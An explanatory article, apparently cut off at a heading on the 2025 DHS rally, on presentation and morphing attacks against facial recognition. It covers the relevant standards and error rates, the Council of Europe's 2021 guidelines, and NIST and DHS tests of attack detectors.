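# Presentation and morphing attacks on facial recognition, and the Council of Europe's call for defences against them

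## How face recognition compares faces and where it can be deceived

Facial recognition automatically identifies people, or checks their identity, from images of their faces. Border gates use it to check travellers against their passports, phones use it in place of a passcode, banks use it to vet customers they never meet, and police forces use it to search for a face among many stored ones. Each use compares pictures, and a person who controls one of the pictures can try to distort the comparison. The simplest way, called a presentation attack, is to hold somebody else's photograph up to the camera or wear a mask. A morphing attack takes longer. Someone applies for a passport with a morph, a portrait blended from two people's faces, in the hope that both can travel on it. In January 2021 the data-protection committee of the Council of Europe, an organisation of European states concerned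 with human rights, told every organisation that uses facial recognition to take measures against both kinds of attack.

### From the camera to the decision

A face recognition system first captures one or more pictures with a camera. Software then finds the face in each picture and discards the surroundings. Finally, another program, nowadays a neural network trained on very large numbers of photographs, turns the face into a list of numbers. This list is usually called a template, as in ROC's *Face Recognition Dictionary* (2018), a glossary by an American maker of face recognition software. Training pushes the network to produce similar lists for two pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people, and nobody needs to know what any single number means.

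The system then compares the fresh template with a stored one and returns a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold the operator has set beforehand, it counts as a match. Scores often run from 0 to 1, but they are not probabilities, so 0.8 does not mean an 80 per cent chance that both faces belong to one person. As ROC warns, a score has no meaning until one knows how that particular algorithm's scores are distributed, and the distribution differs from vendor to vendor. An operator who changes suppliers therefore has to find a new threshold.

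Enrolment is the step at which a system stores the reference picture it will use in all later comparisons. On a phone, this happens when the owner sets it up. For a passport, it happens when the issuing office accepts the applicant's portrait and writes it to the chip in the booklet. Under *Information technology — Vocabulary — Part 37* (2022), a common vocabulary for the field from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, even a single reference on a storage card can count as an enrolment database. A passport chip is much the same, a database of one face that the holder carries for years.

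The vocabulary also divides recognition into verification and identification. In verification, or one-to-one comparison, the system checks whether two face images show the same person, as at a passport gate. In identification, or one-to-many comparison, it searches one face against many stored faces and returns a list of candidates. The operator can ask for a fixed number of the closest candidates, or only for those whose scores exceed a threshold. A system set to return the ten closest faces will return ten even when the person is not in the database.

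*European guide for biometric recognition applications based on ID documents* (2025), a technical specification from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), describes two gate designs. A score-driven gate photographs the traveller repeatedly and compares each picture with the passport portrait until one comparison reaches the threshold or time runs out. A quality-driven gate waits for a good enough picture before making a comparison. Under either design, a traveller who fails goes to an alternative, such as a check with an officer's help.

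The choice of design limits what operators can know about their own gates. A score-driven gate stops taking pictures once one matches the passport presented, so operators cannot use its records of honest travellers to work out how often it would admit an impostor. They could measure this directly by sending people through on other people's passports, but claiming a false acceptance rate of 0.5 per cent requires several thousand independent tests, and CEN does not think a trial of that size is feasible.

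### Where each attack enters

A presentation attack comes at the start of this chain. ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 1* (2023) defines it as a presentation to the capture equipment with the goal of interfering with the operation of the system. The camera and everything behind it work as designed, but the attacker may present a print, a screen, a mask or their own altered face. Make-up counts too, according to a note in ISO/IEC's *Methodologies to evaluate the resistance of biometric systems to morphing attacks* (2025).

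The defence at this point is presentation attack detection, meaning methods that decide whether the camera sees a live, genuine face. Much of the industry calls this liveness detection, but the ISO/IEC framework standard uses that term only for the subset of methods that look for signs of life, such as a pulse or a reaction to a prompt. The distinction matters because an attacker wearing heavy make-up is still alive. No detector can detect intent, and according to the standard, a system may fail to tell an attacker from someone who merely presents their face badly.

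People who attack the camera either want the system to mistake them for someone else (impostors) or want it not to recognise them (concealers). The usual concern is impersonation in verification, where a match grants access, and evasion in identification, where someone on a watch list benefits if the search finds no match. Evasion can also occur in verification. ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2023), which covers testing, mentions that a person forced to unlock a device may obscure their features so that it rejects them.

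A morph enters the system at enrolment, perhaps years before a border camera is involved. The EINSTEIN Consortium's *The Morphing Attack*, a short account from an EU-funded research project, describes the target as the link between one document and one person. The two people whose faces are blended, called contributors, work together. One applies for a passport in their own name with the blended portrait, and the office, seeing a fair likeness, issues a genuine document. The other then travels on it. At the gate, the traveller's face is live and unaltered and the passport is authentic, and only the stored portrait is false.

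Morphing works because face recognition systems have to tolerate changes in appearance. People age, gain weight and grow beards within the life of a passport, and the IEC explains in Security World Market's *New standard to combat AI ID morphing attacks* that morphs exploit this tolerance. The attack also requires an issuing office that accepts photographs from applicants, as many still do according to ISO/IEC's morphing standard. Under trusted capture, the issuing authority controls how the photograph is taken or receives it over a secured channel, so the applicant cannot alter it.

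An injection attack happens between the camera and the software. CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024) describes it as replacing the picture from the capture device with another one before the software extracts its numbers. Nothing false appears in front of the camera. CEN connects the threat to remote identity checks, in which a customer uses a browser or phone app, often on a device the operator does not control. The specification reproduces a diagram from the ISO/IEC framework with nine points of attack on a biometric system, where presentation attacks are Type 1 and injection attacks are Type 2.

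### Errors, with and without an attacker

A recogniser makes mistakes even when nobody is trying to fool it. Patrick Grother, who runs face recognition tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explained in GCN (2018), a government technology magazine, that a single percentage cannot describe an algorithm's accuracy. Two numbers are needed: the false match rate is the share of image pairs showing different people that the recogniser wrongly accepts as one person, and the false non-match rate is the share of image pairs showing the same person that it wrongly rejects.

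An invented test shows why the two belong together. Ten pairs of photographs that each show the same person twice score 0.93, 0.91, 0.88, 0.86, 0.84, 0.81, 0.77, 0.72, 0.66 and 0.58. Ten other pairs that each show two different people score 0.64, 0.55, 0.47, 0.41, 0.38, 0.33, 0.29, 0.24, 0.18 and 0.12.

| Threshold | False match rate | False non-match rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20% (2 of 10) | 0% |
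| 0.60 | 10% (1 of 10) | 10% (1 of 10) |
| 0.70 | 0% | 20% (2 of 10) |
| 0.80 | 0% | 40% (4 of 10) |

No threshold brings both error rates to zero, because the scores of the two groups overlap. One pair of strangers scores 0.64, while one person compared with an older picture of herself scores only 0.58. In this set, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 rejects more genuine pairs without preventing any false matches. Real systems have far lower error rates. In the tests on morphed photographs reported on NIST's *FATE MORPH* page, the thresholds for face recognisers are set to give a false match rate of 0.0001, or one in ten thousand pairs of different people.

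Suppose two contributors are each compared with a morph of their faces and score 0.74 and 0.71. At a threshold of 0.70, the system rejects every stranger in the test but accepts both contributors. To reject them both, the operator must raise the threshold above 0.74, and at 0.75 three of the ten honest pairs also fail. A low false match rate means only that strangers rarely match by chance, so it offers no assurance against two people who have prepared a photograph together. NIST separately counts the share of morphs that match both contributors.

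Ngan and Grother (2025), in *FATE MORPH Part 4B*, NIST's guidance for agencies that want to detect morphs, suggest that investigators look for similarity scores between the usual range for two photos of the same person and the usual range for photos of two different people. But ageing, injury, plastic surgery or a poor selfie will also lower an honest person's score, so a score in this gap only justifies a closer look.

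Software that looks for attacks can make two kinds of error. The missed-attack rate is the share of attacks that it accepts as genuine, and the false-alarm rate is the share of genuine cases that it flags as attacks. The standards abbreviate these rates differently for detectors that judge a presentation at the camera and for detectors that check whether a photograph is a morph.

| Rate | At the camera | For morphs |
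|---|---|---|
| Missed-attack rate | APCER (attack presentation classification error rate) | MACER (morphing attack classification error rate) |
| False-alarm rate | BPCER (bona fide presentation classification error rate) | BSCER (bona fide sample classification error rate) |

Morph detectors also have thresholds, but raising one makes the detector more lenient, because its score measures how suspicious an image is, whereas raising a face recogniser's threshold makes it stricter, because its score measures likeness. In one scenario from Ngan and Grother, a passport office raises its morph detector's threshold until its reviewers can handle the daily number of false alarms, and accepts that it will miss more morphs. In another, an airport adds morph detection to its gates and finds that more honest travellers are rejected. It may then loosen the face recogniser a little to compensate, which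 can let in more impostors who don't use morphs. An agency that adjusts either the detector or the recogniser without considering the other is therefore likely to misjudge how the whole system will perform.

Missed-attack rates need more care than false match rates. Under the ISO/IEC testing standard, testers calculate the missed-attack rate (APCER) separately for each species of attack, meaning each way of producing the artefact. In the standard's example, testers try ten species on two detectors. One detector catches 90 per cent of the attacks overall and the other 85 per cent, so the first looks better. But the first catches nine species every time and the tenth never, while the second catches 85 per cent of each. An attacker who discovers the tenth species can get past the first detector every time. The standard also warns that rates for one set of artefacts do not carry over to another,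 and that two laboratories may not reproduce each other's figures. An APCER of zero therefore means only that the detector caught every attack in that test.

An impostor who fools the detector must still match the face of the person they are impersonating. The testing standard therefore has another measure for whole verification systems, the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), which is the share of impostor attacks that the system accepts.

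### Whether a morph is a presentation attack

The separate columns of abbreviations reflect a disagreement over whether morphing is a kind of presentation attack. The scope of CEN's 2025 guide lists "morphing and other presentation attacks", which treats it as one. The ISO/IEC framework standard excludes morphing attacks from its whole series because the series deals with the capture device, while morphs are introduced during enrolment. It notes, however, that the methods for measuring detectors are similar. The morphing standard defines separate error rates for morphs.

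CEN's phrase fits poorly with the rest of its guide. The guide defines a presentation attack, much as ISO/IEC do, as a presentation to the capture subsystem. Its introduction lists "morphing and presentation attack detection" as if they were separate, and its scope excludes the capture of pictures for passport enrolment, the step at which a morph gets into the passport.

There is some justification for calling morphing a presentation attack, because the definition depends on the goal of the person at the camera and does not require a fake object. A contributor to a morphed passport photo who uses the passport at a gate presents their own face with the intention of deceiving the system. But presentation attack detection could never catch this, because it is supposed to approve a genuine face. Someone has to examine the stored picture instead, either alone (single-image detection, S-MAD) or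 against a trusted photograph of the person presenting it (differential detection, D-MAD). ISO/IEC therefore have the stronger argument on this point. An office buying a detector cannot judge from its APCER how well it would detect a morph submitted by post.

NIST sided with ISO/IEC on 6 June 2025, while the morphing standard was still a final draft, by replacing BPCER with BSCER in its morph evaluation. The change swaps "presentation" for "sample", which is the accurate word for a photograph in a file that is not presented to a camera. Injection attacks also seem to be getting separate treatment, and ISO/IEC has a separate text on them, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, at the working-draft stage.

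A single fraud can be both a presentation attack and a morphing attack. Ngan and Grother describe an applicant showing a printed morph to the camera during remote enrolment, and someone replaying a morph on a tablet in an unattended photo booth. Both use a presentation attack to enrol a morph, and either kind of detector might stop them. If neither does, the morph becomes the reference photograph, and a later presentation check will not catch the fraud because the face in front of the camera is live and genuine.

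## The Council of Europe's 2021 guidelines

The standards bodies deal with presentation attacks and morphs in separate documents. The Council of Europe's *Guidelines on Facial Recognition* (2021) cover both in one sentence, under which organisations using the technology "will take measures to prevent technology-specific attacks, including presentation attacks and morphing attacks". The sixteen-page document mentions neither attack anywhere else, so readers have to infer from the surrounding clauses what the sentence requires and of whom.

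### The authors and the force of their text

The guidelines come from the Consultative Committee of Convention 108, the Council of Europe's treaty on personal data. The committee published them on 28 January 2021, forty years after the Convention opened for signature as the first binding international treaty on the subject. According to the Council of Europe's press release, *Facial recognition* (2021), the committee has experts representing 55 states parties and 20 observer countries. Some of these countries are far from Europe, and at the meeting that discussed a draft of the guidelines, the committee elected members from Senegal and Uruguay to its bureau, the small group that prepares its decisions (Council of Europe, *40th Plenary meeting*, 2020).

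The treaty binds the states that have joined it, but the guidelines are not binding, as Biometric Update's *Council of Europe warns against biometrics-based emotion recognition* reports. The committee presented them as reference measures that governments, manufacturers and users "should follow and apply", and they set no penalties. A bank that ignored the sentence on attacks would be accountable, if at all, under its own country's data-protection law. A regulator might use the guidelines to interpret a general duty of security in that law.

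The committee also relied on a treaty that was not yet in force. Convention 108+, the version modernised by a 2018 protocol, puts biometric data that uniquely identify a person among the special categories that need extra safeguards. By the Council of Europe's *51st meeting of the Bureau* in mid-December 2020, 33 states had signed the protocol and ten had ratified it. The aim was to reach 38 ratifications by 10 October 2023 so that the new version could enter into force in part. Five parties, including Norway and Bulgaria, had declared that they would apply it provisionally. Most of the 55 parties had therefore not ratified the treaty that contained many of the articles the committee cited in January 2021.

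The guidelines address legislators, then developers and manufacturers, then "entities using facial recognition technologies". The sentence on attacks is in the last part, where a footnote defines entities as data controllers (those who decide why and how to process personal data) and, where applicable, the processors who handle it for them, whether public or private. The duty therefore falls on users such as airports, banks and police forces. The part for manufacturers has no matching sentence, although a manufacturer is better placed to build a defence than an airport is. The committee's remedy is for users to extend the requirements by contract to their service providers and business partners, and to refuse access to those that do not comply. A small buyer may lack the bargaining power to impose such terms on a large supplier.

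### How the sentence entered the text

The guidelines build on *Facial Recognition*, a report that the committee commissioned from the lawyer Sandra Azria and the artificial-intelligence consultant Frédéric Wickert. Azria and Wickert (2019) explained that a conventional camera cannot tell a real face from a picture on paper or on a phone, and cited a Dutch association's survey in which a photograph alone fooled 42 of 110 smartphones. They said that infra-red cameras do not register faces in photographs, and considered an infra-red sensor or some equivalent imperative where a face replaces a password.

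The guidelines did not mention morphing. They described the gates at two French airports that compare passengers' faces with their passport photographs, but as a way of shortening queues, and they quoted an industry executive who saw only administrative obstacles to wider use. They did not consider that the passport photograph itself might be false, which an infra-red camera would not have revealed.

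The first draft of the guidelines, the Council of Europe's *Facial Recognition* (2020), appeared on 16 June and reused much of the 2019 report, including the part about infra-red sensors. By January 2021 the committee had rearranged the material considerably.

| Point | Draft of June 2020 | Adopted text of January 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs held up to the camera | Developers should fit infra-red sensors where a face serves as both account and password | No mention of infra-red |
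| Named attacks | None | Presentation attacks and morphing attacks, as a duty of the organisations using the system |
| Examples of security measures | Encryption, virus protection, access controls, staff training | None |
| What an organisation must report | Any breach of the security obligation | Breaches of data security that may seriously interfere with people's rights |

So the committee replaced a specific remedy for one attack with a general duty that covers more. It also treated the problem as one of operational security rather than product reliability, which shifted responsibility from the maker to the user. A general duty does not go out of date with a type of sensor, but the adopted text, unlike the June draft, does not specify what to buy.

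The sentence must have been added in a revision after September 2020, most likely before the bureau's December meeting closed. Azria presented the draft at the Council of Europe's *50th meeting of the Bureau* (2020) at the end of September, when the agenda still listed the June version. The bureau finalised the text in December, gave participants until 8 January to confirm it, and then sent it to the full committee to adopt in writing. The adopted version is the fourth revision.

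It is harder to establish why the committee added it, because the published meeting reports record only that members exchanged views. In its *Submission to the Council of Europe (CoE) Data Protection Committee* (2020), the Greek digital-rights organisation Homo Digitalis approved of the draft's measures to protect datasets against loss and unauthorised use, and asked for more on where datasets come from and on whether facial recognition is necessary at all. It did not mention attacks on the recogniser, though other civil-society groups may have done so.

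Specialists were discussing both attacks that autumn. Biometric Update's *Face morphing threat to biometric identity credentials’ trustworthiness a growing problem* reported that Mei Ngan of NIST had called morphing a significant threat at a conference she organised. ISO (2020) had just described presentation attacks in part 3 of its 19989 series on security evaluation. Azria and Wickert never used the specialists' term "presentation attack", and wrote of passing oneself off as another person. Somebody familiar with the standards probably supplied the wording, although no document connects the committee to Ngan or ISO.

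### What the security section demands

The data-security section begins with the concern that nobody can correct an unauthorised disclosure of facial data. (The June draft compared facial data with a password, which people can change.) It then calls for strong technical and organisational measures against loss and unauthorised access or use during collection, transmission and storage. The sentence on attacks follows in its own paragraph. It is followed by a duty to report breaches, a clause on how security should develop, and a reminder to keep data for the shortest possible time.

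The duty to "prevent" attacks cannot be met literally, because no test can rule out an artefact that nobody has tried. The proportionality clause makes the duty workable by calling for security measures proportionate to the sensitivity of the data, the context and purpose of the system, and the likelihood of harm to individuals. A bank that opens accounts for customers it never meets should therefore do far more to prevent attacks than an office that uses facial recognition to open a door beside a staffed reception desk.

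Measures should also evolve "in response to changing threats and identified vulnerabilities". This may be the most useful clause for holding an operator to account. Suppose an airport installs the best detector on the market, and two years later researchers publish a kind of artefact that it misses. The original purchase was sound, but the airport then falls short of the guidelines unless it responds. The word "including" leaves the list of attacks open, so the guidelines can also cover attacks that the committee did not name. Images injected behind the camera, for which Europe now has a testing standard, fit under "technology-specific attacks".

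The duty to report breaches fits presentation attacks better than morphing attacks. If an impostor uses a customer's photograph to get into her bank account, the impostor sees her personal data, and the bank should notify the supervisory authority and probably the customer. If a traveller crosses a border on a morphed passport, no one's personal data has been exposed to strangers, so the border agency may have had a serious failure that the clause does not require it to report. The agency would have found it harder to stay silent under the June draft, which required reporting when the security obligation itself was breached.

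The duty also has a gap at the point where morphed portraits enter the system. It applies to organisations using facial recognition, and the committee noted that a picture counts as biometric data only when someone processes it by technical means that allow unique identification. A passport office that looks at a portrait sent by post, approves it and stores it may not be using facial recognition. The gate operator clearly is, but it receives the portrait years later and cannot change it. It can compare the portrait with the traveller's live face and look for signs of morphing, which counts as a measure, though a late one. Legislators would have to close the gap. The first part of the guidelines calls for laws that cover the creation of databases as well as their use, but the committee did not connect this with false portraits.

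### Why "technology-specific"

The guidelines do not explain the phrase. The most plausible interpretation is that a recogniser can accept a false input even when ordinary information security works perfectly.

The bank in the earlier example encrypts the customer's template on disk and the connection to her phone. Only two employees can open the database, and the bank logs every access. An impostor then holds her photograph up to the camera. The bank's software receives the picture over a secure connection, compares it with an unaltered template and returns a high similarity score, so the bank accepts the impostor even though every control has worked as intended. With a morph, the controls in a sense even help the attacker, because whatever stops outsiders from altering the stored portrait also preserves the false one.

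Passwords depend on secrecy, which encryption and access control protect, but a face is visible all day and a photograph of it may be online. A system that relies on faces therefore has to establish that the face is physically present and that the reference picture is really of its owner. Conventional security checklists cover neither requirement.

The biometrics researcher Christoph Busch drew much the same distinction while the committee was revising its draft. His slides *Standards and Challenges* (Busch, 2020), dated 3 November, assigned cryptographic protocols to attacks on the transmission channel and presentation attack detection to attacks on the camera. They listed enrolment attacks such as face morphing as a further problem that needed its own countermeasure. The close match with the guidelines makes the reading plausible but does not prove that the drafters had this in mind.

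"Biometric-specific" would be a more exact label than "technology-specific", because neither attack is limited to faces. The ISO/IEC morphing standard also covers iris and finger images. This does not change what an operator has to do. A more serious worry is that an operator may take "technology-specific" to mean optional or exotic, an extra to consider once the firewall is in place. The verbs weigh against that reading, since general security measures "should" be in place, while entities "will" take measures against the attacks. This is weak evidence, however, because the committee never explains its choice of verbs. In the printed edition, the Council of Europe's *Guidelines on facial recognition* (2021), editors changed "will" to "shall" in several other places but left the sentence on attacks unchanged.

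### What the sentence leaves out

The committee defined "affect recognition", "biometric template" and "uncontrolled environment" in footnotes, but did not define either attack. This matters little for morphing, but it makes the scope of the duty on presentation attacks uncertain. The ISO/IEC definition covers people concealing their identity as well as impostors, so it would include someone who wears heavy make-up past a police camera in a public square. Yet the committee wanted a democratic debate on live facial recognition in such places, and raised the possibility of a moratorium. It would be unreasonable to read a data-protection text as obliging the police to defeat citizens' attempts to stay anonymous. The duty is more sensibly read as mainly concerning impersonation, which the committee could have stated in a footnote.

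The guidelines also give no error rates and name no standards. The committee could have cited ISO's existing work on presentation attacks, but it had less to draw on for morphing, because ISO/IEC did not publish its method for testing resistance to morphs until 24 August 2025. An operator in 2021 therefore had no agreed international test to show that its measures against morphing were adequate.

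Other parts of the guidelines fill some of the space, though the committee wrote them with other problems in mind:

- Legislators should use certification to hold makers and users to account. The committee imagined one certificate for structures, such as the design and integration of an algorithm, and another for types of algorithm. A certifier could add attack tests to either.
- Organisations are to follow internationally agreed technical standards, but to ensure the quality of biometric data. A morph can be sharp, evenly lit and correctly framed, and so pass a quality check with ease.
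- Public bodies should evaluate suppliers before they buy, including minimum levels of accuracy. A footnote explains accuracy in terms of false positives and false negatives, the errors that occur without an attacker.
- Every organisation must assess the impact of its system before starting and at regular intervals afterwards, and explain how it can effectively mitigate the risks.

A low false match rate does not protect against morphs, so a public body that followed the procurement clause exactly might buy an accurate system with no defence against them and believe it had done what was required.

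The impact assessment is the most promising of these provisions because it covers risks in general. An airport could use it to list the attacks it expects, the missed-attack rate its supplier has measured for each, and what happens to travellers whom the detector flags by mistake. However, the committee would like organisations to publish their assessments, and the guidelines contain no exception for details that would help attackers, such as a list of the artefacts that beat a detector. A sensible operator would publish the overall method and the false-alarm rate, which matters most to honest travellers, and give the rest only to the supervisory authority.

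### Whose data a morph endangers

A data-protection text protects people whose data somebody else processes. The duty to prevent presentation attacks is therefore easy to justify, because the impostor exploits another person's face. Morphing is a harder case, since the two contributors usually cooperate, so neither has lost control of their data and neither will complain. Sceptics could say that morphing is document fraud, a matter for criminal law and border policing, and that the committee exceeded its remit.

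One possible answer lies in the phrase "unauthorised access or use", the harm that the security section is meant to prevent. The second contributor is using a passport that the state issued to someone else, but the phrase concerns the use of data, and the guidelines do not specify whose authorisation counts. If the data subject's authorisation counts, the first contributor has given it. If the issuing state's counts, the use is unauthorised, but the duty then protects the state's control over its documents more than any person's privacy.

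The duty of accuracy is the better ground. Organisations have to ensure that biometric templates and digital images are accurate, and Article 5 of Convention 108+ contains the same principle. A morph stored as one applicant's portrait is inaccurate because it shows a face that nobody has. The duty rests on the organisation and applies even without a complaint, so the contributors' consent cannot release a passport office or a border agency from it. The guidelines also require organisations to take reasonable steps to correct false matches. A gate that lets the second contributor through on the first one's passport has made a false match, even though somebody planned it.

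This answer also has a weakness. The committee's example of inaccurate data was a poor-quality picture on a watch list, which may lead the police to stop the wrong person. The duty plainly protects an individual in that case, but with a consensual morph it protects the public's trust in passports. The proportionality clause raises the difficulty again because it ties the strength of security measures to the likelihood of harm to individuals. A border agency looking for an excuse could argue that consenting contributors suffer no harm.

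That argument would go too far. An attacker could blend in the face of someone who knows nothing about it, using a picture from social media, and that person would then resemble the portrait in a document they had never seen. Honest travellers also have an interest, because officers who lose trust in passport portraits will check everyone more closely. Still, the objection shows that the committee put morphing in an odd place. It would have fitted better under accuracy, where the reason for the duty is clear and the neighbouring clauses deal with the sources of stored pictures.

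### Collecting more data to protect the data

Defences against attacks need data. A detector at the camera may take infra-red pictures or a short video, or ask the user to turn their head. If it checks for a pulse, it collects information about the body that has nothing to do with identity. But the guidelines require organisations to process only the information they need, to keep it no longer than necessary for the purpose, and to delete templates afterwards. An operator that takes the sentence on attacks seriously seems bound to find it in tension with the rest of the guidelines.

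Data minimisation mostly does not conflict with these defences. It limits an organisation to the data its purpose requires, and a secure identity check requires some proof that the face is live. The detector can analyse the video, return a result and delete the recording within seconds. Detecting morphs at a gate may not need any new kind of data, since the portrait is already in the passport and the gate photographs the traveller anyway. The committee's demand for additional safeguards around data on illness or disability seems to apply directly to detectors that reveal something about health.

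Operators have good reasons to store data from suspected attacks. They can use it as evidence, to train better detectors, and to check whether the current one still works. The clause on evolving threats comes close to encouraging this. But most suspected attacks are not attacks. If a gate handles 10,000 travellers a day, one of them an attacker, and its detector catches the attacker but wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else, it will flag about 101 people, 100 of them innocent. An archive of suspected attacks from that gate would consist almost entirely of innocent travellers' faces.

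The committee did not address this case. Its closest rule requires operators of live facial recognition to delete the templates of passers-by who match nobody, and lets them keep the templates of those who match for a strictly limited time set by law. By the same logic, an operator could keep a flagged picture until a person has reviewed it, then delete it if the alarm was false or keep it for a fixed period if the attack was confirmed. Developers have another option for training, because the adopted text tells them to use synthetic datasets based on sufficiently diverse photographs.

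A passport office that suspects a morph could look for the second contributor by comparing the portrait with every other portrait it holds. That might well work, but it turns a one-to-one check into identification and makes every passport holder part of an investigation. Under the guidelines, identification should in general be reserved for law enforcement, and the law may set a different test of necessity for it than for verification. An office could probably justify such a search for one suspicious application, on a clear legal basis. Searching on every application as a precaution would be much harder to defend under the guidelines, even though they also call for the office to guard against morphs.

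The committee has left these questions to those who apply the guidelines. The printed edition of June 2021 adds nothing about attacks, and by that September members were commenting on another set of guidelines, according to the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on Draft Guidelines on Digital Identity* (2021).

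## US government tests of defences against photographs, screens and masks

The Council of Europe's guidelines give no error rates, so operators cannot use them to judge how well a detector works. Two US agencies have since measured this. NIST ran 82 detection algorithms on stored images in 2023, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested commercial products on volunteers in 2024 and 2025. Both agencies were concerned with unsupervised cameras, such as those used in remote identity checks, where someone applying for a bank account or a public benefit photographs an identity document and then takes a selfie. Because no official is watching, the applicant can show the camera something other than their own face.

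### From printed photographs to custom masks

DHS's 2025 test, the Remote Identity Validation Rally, sorted attacks into three classes by how much effort they take. Paravision (2026), an American face recognition company that took part, describes Class A as printouts and screen replays, Class B as masks or cut-out photographs, and Class C as attacks that need specialised hardware or cost more.

Each artefact copies some properties of a face and lacks others. A printed photograph has the victim's features but is flat and doesn't move. A video on a tablet adds movement. A flexible silicone mask has depth and moves with its wearer, but its surface isn't skin, and it must resemble the victim closely enough for the recogniser to accept it. People who only want to avoid recognition have an easier task, since they don't need to look like a specific person. NIST counted ordinary surgical masks among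 its evasion attacks.

### How a detector tells a face from a copy

The cheapest detectors work from a single ordinary photograph. Paper and screens leave traces in it, such as printing dots, a ripple where a screen's pixel grid interferes with the camera's, or an even sheen where skin would scatter the light. Otroshi Shahreza, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models*, group such cues as texture, colour and frequency (how fine the repeating patterns are). Engineers once listed the cues by hand, but neural networks now learn them from labelled examples. The networks are more accurate, but they also learn the peculiarities of the cameras and lighting in their training pictures, so they do worse when these change.

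Other detectors use extra sensors. A time-of-flight sensor measures how long light takes to reach the face and return, which gives a map of distances on which a photograph is flat. Near-infrared cameras record light that people cannot see, in which ink and screens look unlike skin. Azria and Wickert recommended these cameras to the Council of Europe's committee for this reason. But the operator has to control the capture device to use such sensors. In NIST's report on its test, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) give the example of a passport photo taken in a shop with a generic camera. The issuing agency has only the picture to examine.

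A detector can also issue a challenge. It may prompt the user to blink or turn their head, or flash coloured light from the phone's screen and check that the face reflects the colours in the right order and that the reflections follow the shape of the nose and cheeks. A photograph cannot respond, and an old video shows the response to an earlier challenge, so the attacker has to produce the correct response on the spot. However, challenges take time and give honest people more ways to fail.

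*Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) calls a detector passive if it analyses pictures or video already captured, and active if it needs the user to interact with the device in real time. However, Identy.io entered the rally's active track with a product that asks for no gestures, according to the company's *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026). The active track tested the whole capture process with real users, while the passive track tested software on samples already taken, so differences between their results may partly reflect the test methods.

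### What ISO/IEC 30107 fixes

Part 1 of the ISO/IEC standard gives the definitions and framework, and Part 3 gives the rules for testing, including a separate missed-attack rate for each species of attack. Paravision's *Making sense of DHS RIVR PAD in a world of iBeta* points out that the standard defines no levels of attack and no pass mark. When a vendor advertises a test "to ISO/IEC 30107-3", the laboratory followed a recognised method but chose which attacks to try and how many misses to allow.

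The rally went further than counting each species separately. According to Incode, another company that took part, the published rate is that of the worst subtype of attack within the worst class. A system that misses no attacks of three subtypes and 13 per cent of a fourth is given a rate of 13 per cent, although its average across the four is 3.25 per cent.

An average also depends on what testers include in the test. The results for an algorithm that ID R&D, an American company, entered in NIST's test show how much. The table gives the algorithm's missed-attack rates on six sets of images, with its threshold set to flag 1 per cent of genuine pictures by mistake. The last two columns give the best result of any algorithm at the same false-alarm rate, first for detecting impersonation and then for detecting evasion.

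| Attack | Images in impersonation test | ID R&D's algorithm | Best at impersonation | Best at evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed (type 1) | 1,119 | 10% | 7% | 13% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 2% | 0% | 5% |
| Undisclosed (type 4) | 619 | 42% | 13% | 62% |
| Undisclosed (type 7) | 4,573 | 42% | 1.2% | 14% |
| Printed photo or screen | 1,417 | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |
| The same, edges and hands out of view | 1,417 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 6% |

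Averaging ID R&D's six rates gives 16 per cent. Pooling all 9,352 images gives 25 per cent, because nearly half are of type 7. Without the type 7 images, the pooled figure drops to 8 per cent, although the software is the same. An attacker who knows the software's weaknesses will not use photographs and will get through 42 per cent of the time.

### NIST's 2023 test

NIST invited developers worldwide to submit algorithms in January and February 2023, and 45 developers submitted 82. All the algorithms were meant to detect impersonation, and 27 were also meant to detect evasion. NIST ran them on its own computers, using about 20,000 attack images and 21,000 genuine ones, none of which the developers could see. If an algorithm failed to process an image, NIST counted it as having flagged an attack. The test covered only passive software and excluded depth sensors, infra-red light, challenges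 to the user and injected images.

NIST tested software against nine types of attack but named only those that several developers' software detected well, partly so that developers would not tune their software to the others. This makes the results harder to use, since a bank can learn that no algorithm detected type 4 well but not what to watch for.

Detection varied widely by type of attack. Ten algorithms missed fewer than 1 per cent of printed photographs and screens in the impersonation test. The best algorithm missed 13 per cent of type 4 attacks, and the tenth best missed 59 per cent. Mei Ngan, who led the study, said in NIST's announcement, "Some developers’ algorithms could catch two or three types, but none caught them all."

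The ordinary photo and screen images usually show the edge of the paper or tablet and the attacker's hands. When NIST zoomed in to remove these, error rates rose for every algorithm. Of the four algorithms that had missed no attacks in the ordinary images, two still did very well on the zoomed images, a third missed 2.8 per cent of attacks, and the fourth dropped out of the top ten. The weaker algorithms had evidently relied in part on seeing a hand holding a tablet.

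The best algorithm missed none of the 207 silicone-mask images, but a set this small leaves its true miss rate uncertain. If the images were independent, an algorithm with a true miss rate of about 1.4 per cent would still miss none of them one time in twenty.

NIST reported each algorithm at two settings because operators differ in which errors they can tolerate. Border gates handle crowds of honest people with few staff, so they would limit false alarms to 1 per cent and accept the resulting misses. A bank guarding accounts would rather limit misses and accept more false alarms. For photographs the choice hardly matters, since the best algorithm could hold misses to 1 per cent while flagging one genuine picture in 10,000. For type 4 attacks, the best algorithm flagged 20 per cent of genuine pictures when misses were held to 1 per cent. A bank would be unlikely to turn away a fifth of its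 customers, so it would have to let some of these attacks through or use a different kind of detector.

Ngan and her colleagues added the scores that four of the more accurate algorithms gave each image, and the total did better than the best single algorithm in every impersonation category and most evasion categories. Adding scores helps when the algorithms fail on different images, because three confident scores outweigh one mistaken one, but not when all four fail on the same images.

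Video improved detection less reliably. Many algorithms did better with a video than with a single still from the same session, but one of the strongest, from Kakao Brain in South Korea, missed 1 per cent of attacks in stills and 4 per cent in video. The comparison used only 79 attacks, so that difference is two or three recordings.

### The 2025 rally

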